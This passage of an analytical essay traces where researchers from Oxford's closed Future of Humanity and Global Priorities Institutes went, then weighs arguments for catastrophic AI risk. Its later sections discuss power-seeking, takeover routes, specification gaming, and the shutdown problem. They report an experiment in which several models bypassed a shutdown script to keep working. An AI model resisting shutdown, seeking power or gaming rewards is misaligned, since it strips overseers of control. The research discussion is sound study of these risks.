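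The future of the economics lecture is less clear. GPI and Oxford's Department of Economics set it up in 2018 in memory of the economist Tony Atkinson (Global Priorities Institute, *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2019*, 2019). The department could continue the series without GPI, but no lecture since the closure has come to light. A two-day meeting in September 2026 also honours Atkinson (Nuffield College, *The Atkinson Conference on Economic and Social Inequality*), but it is about inequality and is organised by three other Oxford bodies, so it is not a continuation of GPI's series.

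## Where did the researchers go?

Some former staff of FHI and GPI kept jobs in Oxford, and others went to other universities, AI companies or small research organisations funded by donations. FHI's staff marked the closure with a pub gathering they call its wake, where Ord gave the eulogy. According to Ough, Ord said that FHI's offspring were alive and well. He added that perhaps nothing would replace the particular kind of organisation it had been, but that maybe this was okay.

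### Present posts

The table lists nine people who held senior posts at one of the institutes or became well known for research they did there or afterwards. For seven of them, the source for their post is their own website or that of an employer or host institution. Ough is the source for Armstrong and for Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who spent time at FHI and later led alignment work at the AI company OpenAI. Ough did much of his reporting in 2024, so either may have moved since.

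| Destination | Researcher | Former institute | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (2) | Hilary Greaves | GPI | Professor of Philosophy |
| | Toby Ord | FHI | Senior researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Another university (2) | Lucius Caviola | GPI | Assistant professor, Cambridge |
| | David Thorstad | GPI | Assistant professor, Vanderbilt |
| Independent research organisation (3) | Nick Bostrom | FHI | Director of research, Macrostrategy Research Initiative |
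| | William MacAskill | GPI | Senior research fellow, Forethought |
| | Anders Sandberg | FHI | Researcher, Institute for Futures Studies, Stockholm |
| AI company (2) | Stuart Armstrong | FHI | Co-founder and chief mathematician of an AI safety start-up |
| | Jan Leike | FHI | Researcher, Anthropic |
| Government (0) | | | |

The sample of nine is small and leaves out prominent people whose posts in late 2026 are unconfirmed, among them Dafoe, Cotton-Barratt, Hammond and the alignment researcher Owain Evans from FHI, and Tarsney, Wilkinson and Mogensen from GPI. It also over-represents senior researchers, which may be why nobody in it works for a government. Ough writes that people from FHI now work in government agencies and think tanks as well as in the leading AI laboratories.

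Some of these people would have moved anyway. Thorstad went to Vanderbilt University in Tennessee in August 2023, after three years as a postdoctoral fellow at GPI and two years before it closed (*David Thorstad CV*). Caviola, a psychologist, was at GPI from 2023 to 2025. He now directs the Digital Minds lab at Cambridge, where his post is in the social science of AI. Greaves was a professor at Oxford in 2022–23, according to *Hilary Greaves' home page*, and still is. A more recent Rutgers profile, *Hilary Greaves*, lists global prioritisation as her main research interest, so a senior philosopher at Oxford still works on GPI's central subject.

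For several others, the sources are clearer about their work than about their employers. Ough reports that Drexler continues to work on AI governance and strategy, and Forethought counts him among its outside collaborators. Thornley wrote the paper *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026) with MacAskill, and Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar, wrote another with MacAskill in March 2026. Will, Mitch and colleagues report in *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, an issue of a newsletter on digital minds, that Bales, GPI's last acting director, has written about the politics of AI consciousness with Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind. The newsletter does not make clear whether Bales works there too. A University of Oxford staff list still named Mogensen as assistant director of GPI in July 2025, the month the institute closed.

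### The successor organisations

FHI's AI governance team left first and has continued its work since 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its members stayed together because they left as a team, while FHI's remaining staff dispersed when their contracts ended.

AI governance research also continued at Oxford. Ord is a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and sits on GovAI's board, according to the initiative's *Dr Toby Ord*. The initiative is part of the Oxford Martin School, which funded FHI's first years. Robert Trager and Michael Osborne direct the initiative, which has at least 18 staff and affiliates, including a legal researcher and a lead for technical AI governance.

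Ord still studies threats to humanity's long-term future, especially those from AI. In Wiblin's 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord described 14 common mistakes in thinking about when AI will match the full range of human abilities. At least in Ord's case, the University was right to predict that FHI's work would continue elsewhere in Oxford.

Forethought is the clearest attempt to recreate what FHI did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, calls it "basically a spiritual successor to the FHI" in an endorsement printed in Forethought's appeal to donors, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world*. In its launch announcement, Forethought named two models, FHI and a team at Open Philanthropy that had written long reports on big questions, including when advanced AI might arrive. But Forethought's origins are closer to GPI. MacAskill,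 Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started it in mid-2024, using what remained of the Forethought Foundation, GPI's old neighbour, to get its operations going.

Forethought is a non-profit company in Oxford that is not part of the University. Its purpose, according to its *About us* page, is to work out how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. By October 2026 it had 13 staff, nine of them researchers, making it about a third the size of FHI at its peak. It concentrates on problems other than alignment, such as the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power, and the question of what a very good future would look like.

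At its launch, Forethought planned to stay small and to write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government instead of working directly with policymakers. Within about a year and a half, it was planning to hire at least three more researchers and develop its own policy proposals. It said it was already advising staff at leading AI companies on some of the risks it had identified. An organisation this close to the companies may influence them sooner than an academic institute would, but it has more reason to care what they think of its work.

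Much less is public about Bostrom's organisation. *Media resources and contact information*, a page on his website, describes him as founder and director of research of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy, one of FHI's core subjects, is the study of how present actions may influence humanity's long-term future. According to a forum post, *Nick Bostrom’s website now lists him as “Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative”*, the initiative became a registered company in August 2023. Its director was Toby Newberry, who had spent a few years at FHI and GPI.

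The University's inquiry into Bostrom ended in August 2023, some months before the faculty announced that it would let FHI's last contracts lapse. Bostrom and his colleagues may have been preparing to leave, or they may have wanted a company to work alongside FHI. No funder or staff list for the company has come to light. Bostrom's recent work includes the ethics of digital minds, and he is writing another book on a topic he has not disclosed. Ough had thought that *Deep Utopia* (2024) might be Bostrom's last book, because Bostrom believed advanced AI was too close for projects that take years.

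Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research at the Institute for Futures Studies, a research foundation in Stockholm where Greaves had been a visiting professor. According to the institute's *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*, the centre had a three-year term, from 2023 to 2025, and received its money through Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation. Seven of its nine researchers were philosophers. AI was a small part of their programme, which also covered the management of space, the collapse of societies, relations between humans and animals, and personal identity in emulated minds. The philosopher Karim Jebari, who led the centre at first, writes in *Karim Jebari* that he "recently led" it, which suggests that it ended on schedule.

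Six of the nine, including Sandberg, now belong to a new centre at the same institute, led by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and the sociologist Pontus Strimling. The Institute for Futures Studies' *PRESCIENT* describes a centre that will forecast the effects of AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and robotics on society, assess which outcomes are desirable, and advise governments. The centre also plans a laboratory where engineers will turn the research into software and other tools. The programme is much more practical than FHI's, and most of it is still at the planning stage.

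Digital minds, one of the last subjects FHI took up, now has its own organisations, including the non-profit Eleos AI Research. In 2025 Eleos expanded and organised a conference on AI consciousness and welfare, according to *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the field. With Anthropic's help, it also assessed the welfare of one of the company's models. A philosophy institute would have found it hard to get that kind of access, but an assessor who needs a company's cooperation is in a weaker position to criticise it.

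Robert Long, formerly of FHI, and Patrick Butlin of GPI had already co-written *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) with researchers outside Oxford. GPI includes the paper in its final list of publications. Kyle Fish, another of the paper's ten authors, went to work at Anthropic.

### What changed with the move

FHI never required its researchers to teach, and those who went to non-profits still didn't have to. The change was probably bigger for Thorstad and Caviola, since assistant professors normally teach and supervise students as well as doing research.

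A university post did not always offer more job security than work elsewhere. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2024, and his professorship ended in the year his institute closed. Greaves kept her professorship after the Global Priorities Institute closed. MacAskill had been an associate professor of moral philosophy before he joined Forethought, whose first funds were due to run out in about March 2026. Forethought wanted another $1–2 million, partly to secure itself for two years, which is no longer than the two- or three-year contracts most researchers had at FHI. The Mimir Center, where Sandberg worked, had a three-year term, as FHI originally did, but he had a new centre to join in the same building.

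Publishing is faster outside the University. Forethought published more than 20 papers in its first year, mainly on its own website. Its *William MacAskill* page lists six articles he published between 23 February and 23 June 2026, four of them with co-authors. By contrast, GPI's *Essays on Longtermism* took roughly three years to go from promised chapters to print.

Forethought publishes quickly partly because it does without journals. FHI had also moved away from journals once it could do without them, so Forethought's approach differs more from GPI's than from FHI's. GPI's final list has 13 works by philosophers on the risks of AI, six of which had appeared in academic journals. GPI needed such papers to win over other academics, but Forethought mostly writes for people who already take advanced AI seriously and will read a paper without a journal's approval.

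Doing without referees also has a drawback. On Forethought's fundraising page, a commenter called Serhat criticised its paper on whether automating AI research would set off an explosion in AI progress. The answer depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much progress extra research produces. Serhat pointed out that the estimates for computer vision ran from 0.8 to 2.4, a range that includes the threshold for an explosion. Serhat also objected that the paper used the number of researchers as a proxy for the amount of research they do. A good referee would press the authors on both points before publication. Forethought says that it seeks outside feedback to catch mistakes, but Forethought, rather than a journal's editor, chooses whom to ask.

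Raising and spending money has become easier. Forethought can take a donation and hire whomever it likes, without the obstacles that made Kulveit lose the grant for his Covid forecasts. It raised $5.2 million in the 12 months to about December 2025. Open Philanthropy's awards to GPI averaged about $2.3 million a year over the institute's life, although GPI had other donors too. So donors were still willing to fund research by one of GPI's founders in the year it closed, at least if the research was about AI.

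It is less clear whether the successors have a wider range of funders. Forethought began with two wealthy donors, whom its announcement did not name. One reader asked why, saying that conflicts of interest are common in AI. Forethought has since found more donors, including institutions, but Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated it and recommended it to donors in their networks. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was the largest funder of both Oxford institutes.

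Neel Nanda, who made a grant to Forethought, wrote on the same appeal page that Open Philanthropy endorsed Forethought but could not fund it directly, for reasons he considered unimportant. He had asked Open Philanthropy and Longview for their opinions before making the grant. A bad review from Coefficient Giving could therefore cost Forethought much of its income, even though others provide the money.

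Research on digital minds depends on the same few funding decisions. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Good Ventures, a foundation that takes recommendations from Coefficient Giving, "appears now open" to supporting the subject. In a field this small, researchers have to watch one foundation's policy closely. The Stockholm institute has broader funding. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Funding*, most of its money comes from the Swedish state budget and from competitive public and private research grants. Sandberg's new centre also plans to take on projects with industry, under clauses meant to protect its independence.

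None of these organisations combines philosophy, economics and psychology as GPI did. Forethought has staff with backgrounds in philosophy, economics, computer science, history, physics and mathematics, but does not mention psychology. Caviola continues his work on how people respond to AI at Cambridge, away from most of the philosophers and economists he worked with at GPI. PRESCIENT comes closest, with 18 researchers who include philosophers, sociologists, political scientists, a demographer and a psychologist. It plans to forecast the effects of AI on economic growth, jobs and inequality, but none of the 18 is listed as an economist.

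## How strong is the argument that AI could be catastrophic?

Much of the research that moved out of Oxford with FHI's and GPI's staff starts from the idea that advanced AI could do enormous harm. Two arguments support this idea. The first is that capable AI systems with goals will tend to seek power, and the second is that AI could improve itself so fast that people lose control of it. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote about the drives of AI systems in 2008. Bostrom gave both ideas their best-known philosophical form in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*.

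The clearest short review is *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, two of whom were then at Oxford. They leave aside harm from human error or misuse and ask whether AI systems themselves could be the danger. They conclude that the main questions are unsettled. The weakest step in the argument is from an AI seeking some power to it taking over.

### The power-seeking argument

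Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Some advanced AI systems will have goals, and will choose actions because they promote those goals.
2. Power helps with almost any goal, so many of these systems will seek it.
3. Some of them will be able to get a great deal of it.
4. Their goals will differ from ours in ways that make this catastrophic.
5. People will build and use such systems anyway.

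The second premise rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals help with a wide range of final goals. The usual examples are gaining resources, improving oneself and avoiding shutdown. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or rent computers, and it couldn't prove any more theorems after being switched off. The thesis could be true of only some of these subgoals. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself, because it couldn't be sure the improved version would share its goals.

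In support of the third premise, Bales and colleagues describe several ways AI could gain power, none of which requires it to be conscious. An AI might be far better than people at useful tasks such as hacking or trading. Software is easy to copy, so large numbers of less brilliant systems might cooperate. People might also hand power over, as an army does when it lets software control its drones.

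The fourth premise draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that an AI with the general intelligence to threaten humanity would also reflect on its goals and revise bad ones. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people have threatened millions without revising their goals. But the thesis shows only that dangerous goals are possible, and the reason to expect them comes from how developers train AI.

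In reinforcement learning, developers let a system attempt a task, score the result and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may reward the wrong thing. One system that was supposed to win a boat race got points for hitting targets along the way, so it steered in circles collecting points and never finished. Even when the score rewards the right thing, a system can learn a goal that fails in other situations. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting them after the researchers removed the monsters.

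As for the fifth premise, companies have good commercial reasons not to cause a disaster, but that helps only if they can foresee one. Competition may leave them little time for safety work, and a system might behave well during development and badly after release.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out a version of the argument with six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Because the probabilities multiply, small disagreements about each premise can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Assigning 80% to every premise gives 26% for the conclusion, while assigning 70% gives 12%. Carlsmith's own estimate was above 10% by 2070.

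### Would a competent AI have to maximise something?

Some writers have tried to support the first premise with a theorem. If an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, three swaps can leave it with its original drink and three pence poorer. A capable AI would presumably avoid such losses. These writers argue that the only way to avoid them all is to maximise expected utility, which is the average of how much the agent wants each possible outcome, weighted by probability.

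In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) finds fault with every step of the argument. The theorem needs four conditions on an agent's preferences, and nobody has shown that violating one of them, continuity, leads to a guaranteed loss. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to reduce even a tiny risk of disaster. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk in return.

A competent AI also might not avoid exploitation. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce the same circular preferences as in the drinks example, yet companies survive fierce competition. To exploit circular preferences, a trader must know about them and control the right goods, and fraudsters usually find it easier to lie. Developers may therefore do better to teach an AI about finance than to make its preferences perfectly consistent.

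Even if the theorem applied to AI, it would predict very little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A machine that sits idle, for example, maximises the utility of sitting idle. Bales accepts only that pressure to be competent probably brings AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially where somebody is likely to exploit the AI.

His reply defeats one quick argument for the first premise, but the premise has other support. Goals help a system carry out a long task, so developers have a reason to build them in, and training may produce them even if developers don't. FHI's Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of advanced AI without building systems that have goals of their own. Companies have since built AI agents and sell them as ordinary products. It is less clear whether an agent that pursues a goal for the length of a task has the lasting kind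 of goal the argument needs.

### From wanting power to taking over

GPI's working paper series also included the most detailed attack on the second premise, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which appeared more than a year after he had left for Vanderbilt. Thorstad points out that power could be useful to many agents without their pursuing it, and that agents could pursue some power without pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control. The catastrophe argument needs the strongest claim, that agents would pursue that much power, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

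Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put power-seeking on a mathematical footing. Their model agent moves between states, each with a reward. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the different rewards the agent might have. Roughly, a state has more power if an agent there could do well under many different sets of goals.

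A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, including shutdown, each with a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the states, and only six put the highest reward on shutdown. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this and conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

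Thorstad replies by imagining that the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same method of counting states, most agents would then choose Dreamland. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix, quite apart from Thornley's more serious work on agents that accept shutdown. But if a clever agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

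He makes a related point about people. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, insult her, rob her or murder her. If that person's values were assigned to these options at random, they would probably favour doing something awful. This is no reason to expect awful behaviour, because people don't get their values at random, and neither do AI systems. This answers the theorem well, but it is a weaker answer to the whole argument, because training could push systems towards a bad goal without choosing goals at random.

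In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that training may produce some unwanted goals, but says that it takes more argument to show that any would be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anybody. He also argues that the well-known examples of bad goals often involve very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

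That exchange is weak evidence. GPT-4o was an old model by June 2026, and its answer shows that it can recognise the right action but not that it would take that action when rewarded for something else. Thorstad himself had distinguished between an AI's moral understanding and its moral motivation in 2024.

He may also be asking his opponents to prove more than they need to. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale. A single very capable system could be enough. But believers in the risk still have to explain why companies would be likely to produce such a system, and they can't do that by counting possible goals.

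Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer in an AI takeover. Humans are dominated if AI has illegitimate power over what they do. They are incapacitated if they can no longer build good lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter. They are disenfranchised if humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. One can happen without the others. For example, people might live comfortably but have no say in the future of their world.

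Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require AI to gain an extreme amount of power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. He still thinks the possibility is worth studying.

### The self-improvement argument

If AI improved itself very quickly, it would be easier to see how a system could gain that much power. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in three steps: there will be AI as capable as humans, soon afterwards AI more capable than most humans, and soon after that AI far beyond any human. He argued that each step holds unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

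The last step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A designer that is 10% better would then build a successor that is at least 10% better than itself. In Bostrom's version, the rate of improvement is the effort going into AI, weighted by its quality, divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Once AI does most of the work, each improvement in AI increases that effort.

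Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five grounds for doubting that such growth would last:

- **The claim is extraordinary.** In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Such a claim needs very strong evidence. A 1960 model of population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.
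- **Good ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the remainder stayed the same, the whole would run only ten times faster.
- **Physical limits get in the way.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
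- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains.

These grounds differ in strength. The bottleneck argument is compatible with a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI research into a year. The linear gains in chess are larger than they sound, because ratings are logarithmic and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. Physical limits must stop growth eventually, but perhaps only after AI has far surpassed human ability.

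Thorstad is more convincing when criticizing the positive case. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one comparison, between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing important. Turing worked at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Bostrom supposes that computers doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The later version of Thorstad's paper calls the growth assumptions "undersupported", which fits the evidence better than "implausible", the word used in the first version (Thorstad 2022).

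Bales and colleagues think that neither side has made a fully convincing case. They add that the proportionality thesis may not make sense. If we can only rank minds from less to more intelligent, nothing can be 10% more intelligent than something else, just as coming second in a race doesn't mean taking twice as long as the winner. But they note that the thesis only has to hold until AI is far more capable than people.

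### The growth question in numbers

Measuring software efficiency instead of intelligence avoids the problem of units. Suppose software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, and its research output doubles whenever software efficiency does, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

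| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 years |
| 2.4 | 0.67 | 3.0 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress slows down only when r is below 1 and speeds up when r is above 1. At r = 1.5, for example, each doubling takes 59% more research than the last, but the researchers have become twice as productive.

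Forethought's published estimates for computer vision run from 0.8 to 2.4, the second and last rows of the table. Across that range, a thousandfold improvement could take as little as three years, or as long as 25 if progress slows. Besides the problem Serhat raised with how Forethought measures research, results for computer vision may not carry over to today's general-purpose models.

Thorstad's own example shows that ideas getting harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Chip progress didn't explode, because the research was still done by people rather than by the chips themselves.

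His last ground, that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, is a more serious problem for the model. Software that is twice as efficient may not do twice as much useful research, particularly if experiments have to wait for scarce chips. If each doubling of efficiency raised research output by only 40%, then even at r = 1.5 each doubling would take 13% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. Nobody has a good measurement of how much each doubling raises research output either.

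The model also applies only once AI does all the research. If AI doubled human researchers' productivity and then raised it no further, every later doubling of software would take half as long as it otherwise would, but each would still take longer than the one before because it needs more research. An explosion would happen only if the boost to productivity kept growing.

### If there is no explosion

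Carlsmith's version of the power-seeking argument doesn't need AI to improve itself explosively. Thorstad welcomes this, but thinks slower progress leaves the argument's supporters with more to prove. Rivals would have time to compete with the leading system, and people would have time to learn about AI and respond. The systems would also be weaker. Carlsmith gives them powers such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons, and Thorstad wants a much fuller account of how these could end in an existential catastrophe. He notes that even the deliberate misuse of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

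The point about rivals matters most if one system has to take over alone. Bales describes a more gradual route, in which AI systems come to outnumber people and run parts of the economy and the armed forces. No single system would need a lead over the others, but they would have to cooperate. Their cooperation would depend partly on whether they could make deals with one another more easily than with people, and on whether people had anything to offer them.

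Thorstad adds that if the danger is distant, today's safety work may be useless by the time it arrives, just as methods designed for older, logic-based programs might be useless for today's AI. This is a reason to delay safety work only if powerful AI is far away. The growth model can't be used to determine whether it is, because the model describes how progress would change once AI does the research, but not when that will begin.

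## Can an AI be designed not to resist being switched off?

If a dangerous AI would always let people switch it off, much of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe would fail. Elliott Thornley began a research programme on this question at GPI and has continued it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) calls the approach constructive decision theory. Decision theorists usually study how people choose, or how they ought to. Thornley uses their methods to work out how we would want an artificial agent to choose, and then tries to train an agent that chooses that way.

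The shutdown problem is to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses its off-button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Google DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is easy to switch off, because it has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it. An agent with a web browser or a robot arm might have both. An agent that preferred to be switched off would be little better, since it might misbehave to get someone to press the button.

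### Three theorems about off-buttons

Thornley considers an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent the pressing of it, or try to cause it. Its choice affects only the probability that the button gets pressed. The First Theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to follow.
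3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
4. It doesn't care if probability moves between two outcomes that it ranks equally.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
6. It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the one and a lower chance of the other.

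Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers the alternative. Suppose guarding the button cuts the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. Guarding gives an agent that would rather keep running a better chance of what it prefers, and by the third condition the agent has no objection to guarding in itself.

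It would therefore help if the agent had no preference about when it shuts down. The Second Theorem shows that this will be rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, even the slightest improvement to the long run will make the agent prefer it.

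Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. It can find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and for runs of the same length it prefers more facts to fewer. Pairing each possible short run with each possible long run gives 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference between the two runs in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

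The Third Theorem shows that the time and energy tampering usually takes won't reliably deter a patient agent, meaning one that will accept less now for more later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and sees no value in an extra period in which it discovers nothing. It must then prefer 101 facts in the second period to 50 facts followed by immediate shutdown, so it would give up all 50 first-period facts to avoid that shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more. Developers could make an agent impatient, but an agent that cares only about the next moment is of little use.

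The obvious way to break the third condition is to punish the agent in training whenever it tampers with the button. Thornley thinks this can only be part of a solution. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn not to block it but still lie, make threats or build a decoy button. Its aversion to tampering might also give way when it has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to check for either problem.

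### What if somebody asks it to stop?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the agent in the First Theorem hasn't been asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running in general but to stop when asked. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on would be disastrous.

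Other researchers have tried to build on that second point by making an AI uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a request to stop as evidence about its own goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this uncertainty with incomplete preferences, which are also central to Thornley's solution.

But an AI that learns from a request still has to care about what it learns. Thornley wants protection in case training goes wrong and the AI doesn't care. Thorstad again replies that a flaw in training needn't be bad enough to cause a catastrophe, which here would require an AI indifferent even to an emphatic warning. He is right that the theorem doesn't show that such indifference is likely, so it adds less to the case for catastrophe than it may seem to. The engineering project needs only the weaker assumption that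 developers can't be sure their AI cares enough.

Experiments on real systems are also hard to interpret. Thorstad discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown and answered further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

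A Google DeepMind team then removed the resistance in three models by also explaining how to comply, which suggests that much of it came from conflicting or unclear instructions. The models were from 2025, and leaving them on would have caused no harm. The experiment shows that models can work around a shutdown to finish a task, but it is poor evidence of what they would do if the stakes were high.

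### Caring about coins but not about time

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes avoiding the theorems' conclusions by giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent should have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any two of different lengths. GPI published the paper in its working paper series in the year the institute closed.

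Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. The table compares two agents that collect coins and can have a short run or a long one. The first starts out exactly indifferent between a short run with two coins and a long run with three, and the second satisfies POST.

| Options | Indifferent agent | POST agent |
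|---|---|---|
| Short run with 2 coins, or long run with 3 | Chooses at random | Chooses at random |
| Short run with 2 coins, or long run with 4 | Always takes the long run | Chooses at random |
| Long run with 3 coins, or long run with 4 | Always takes 4 coins | Always takes 4 coins |
| Short run with 2 coins, or long run with 1,000 | Always takes the long run | Chooses at random |

One extra coin is enough to decide the indifferent agent's choice, but no number of coins will make the POST agent favour a length. We can't describe the POST agent by giving each option a score. The short run would have to score the same as both long runs in the first two rows, but the long run with four coins would have to score more than the one with three.

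People have milder versions of this pattern. Somebody might be torn between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still be torn when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. A large enough change would settle the choice for a person, but no change would settle it for a POST agent.

It would be alarming if a deployed AI chose at random whether to obey its off-button. Thornley replies that real actions almost never guarantee a particular length of life. They change the odds of living for different lengths of time, so the agent has to choose between gambles. Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility as if it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment.

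Suppose an AI cares only about making paperclips. It has a 50% chance of being switched off early, in which case it makes four paperclips. Otherwise it makes ten. It could cut the chance of early shutdown to 10% by guarding its off switch, but the effort would leave it making only three paperclips in a short run or nine in a long one. Guarding raises the average from 7 to 8.4, so an ordinary maximiser guards the switch. A neutral agent only compares runs of the same length, three paperclips with four and nine with ten. Guarding is worse in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone, even with a goal that nobody would have wanted it to have.

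Thornley therefore describes POST as a third line of defence, for use if developers fail to make an AI do what people want and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Neutrality stops an agent from giving something up to delay shutdown, but not from doing something that helps its goal however long the agent runs and also happens to delay shutdown. Moving itself to a faster server might do both.

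### Training agents to toss a coin

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way of training very simple agents to satisfy POST. The agents move around a grid collecting coins. In the main example, the game ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one.

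The agent plays a series of games on the same grid. Its reward for collecting a coin is

Reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

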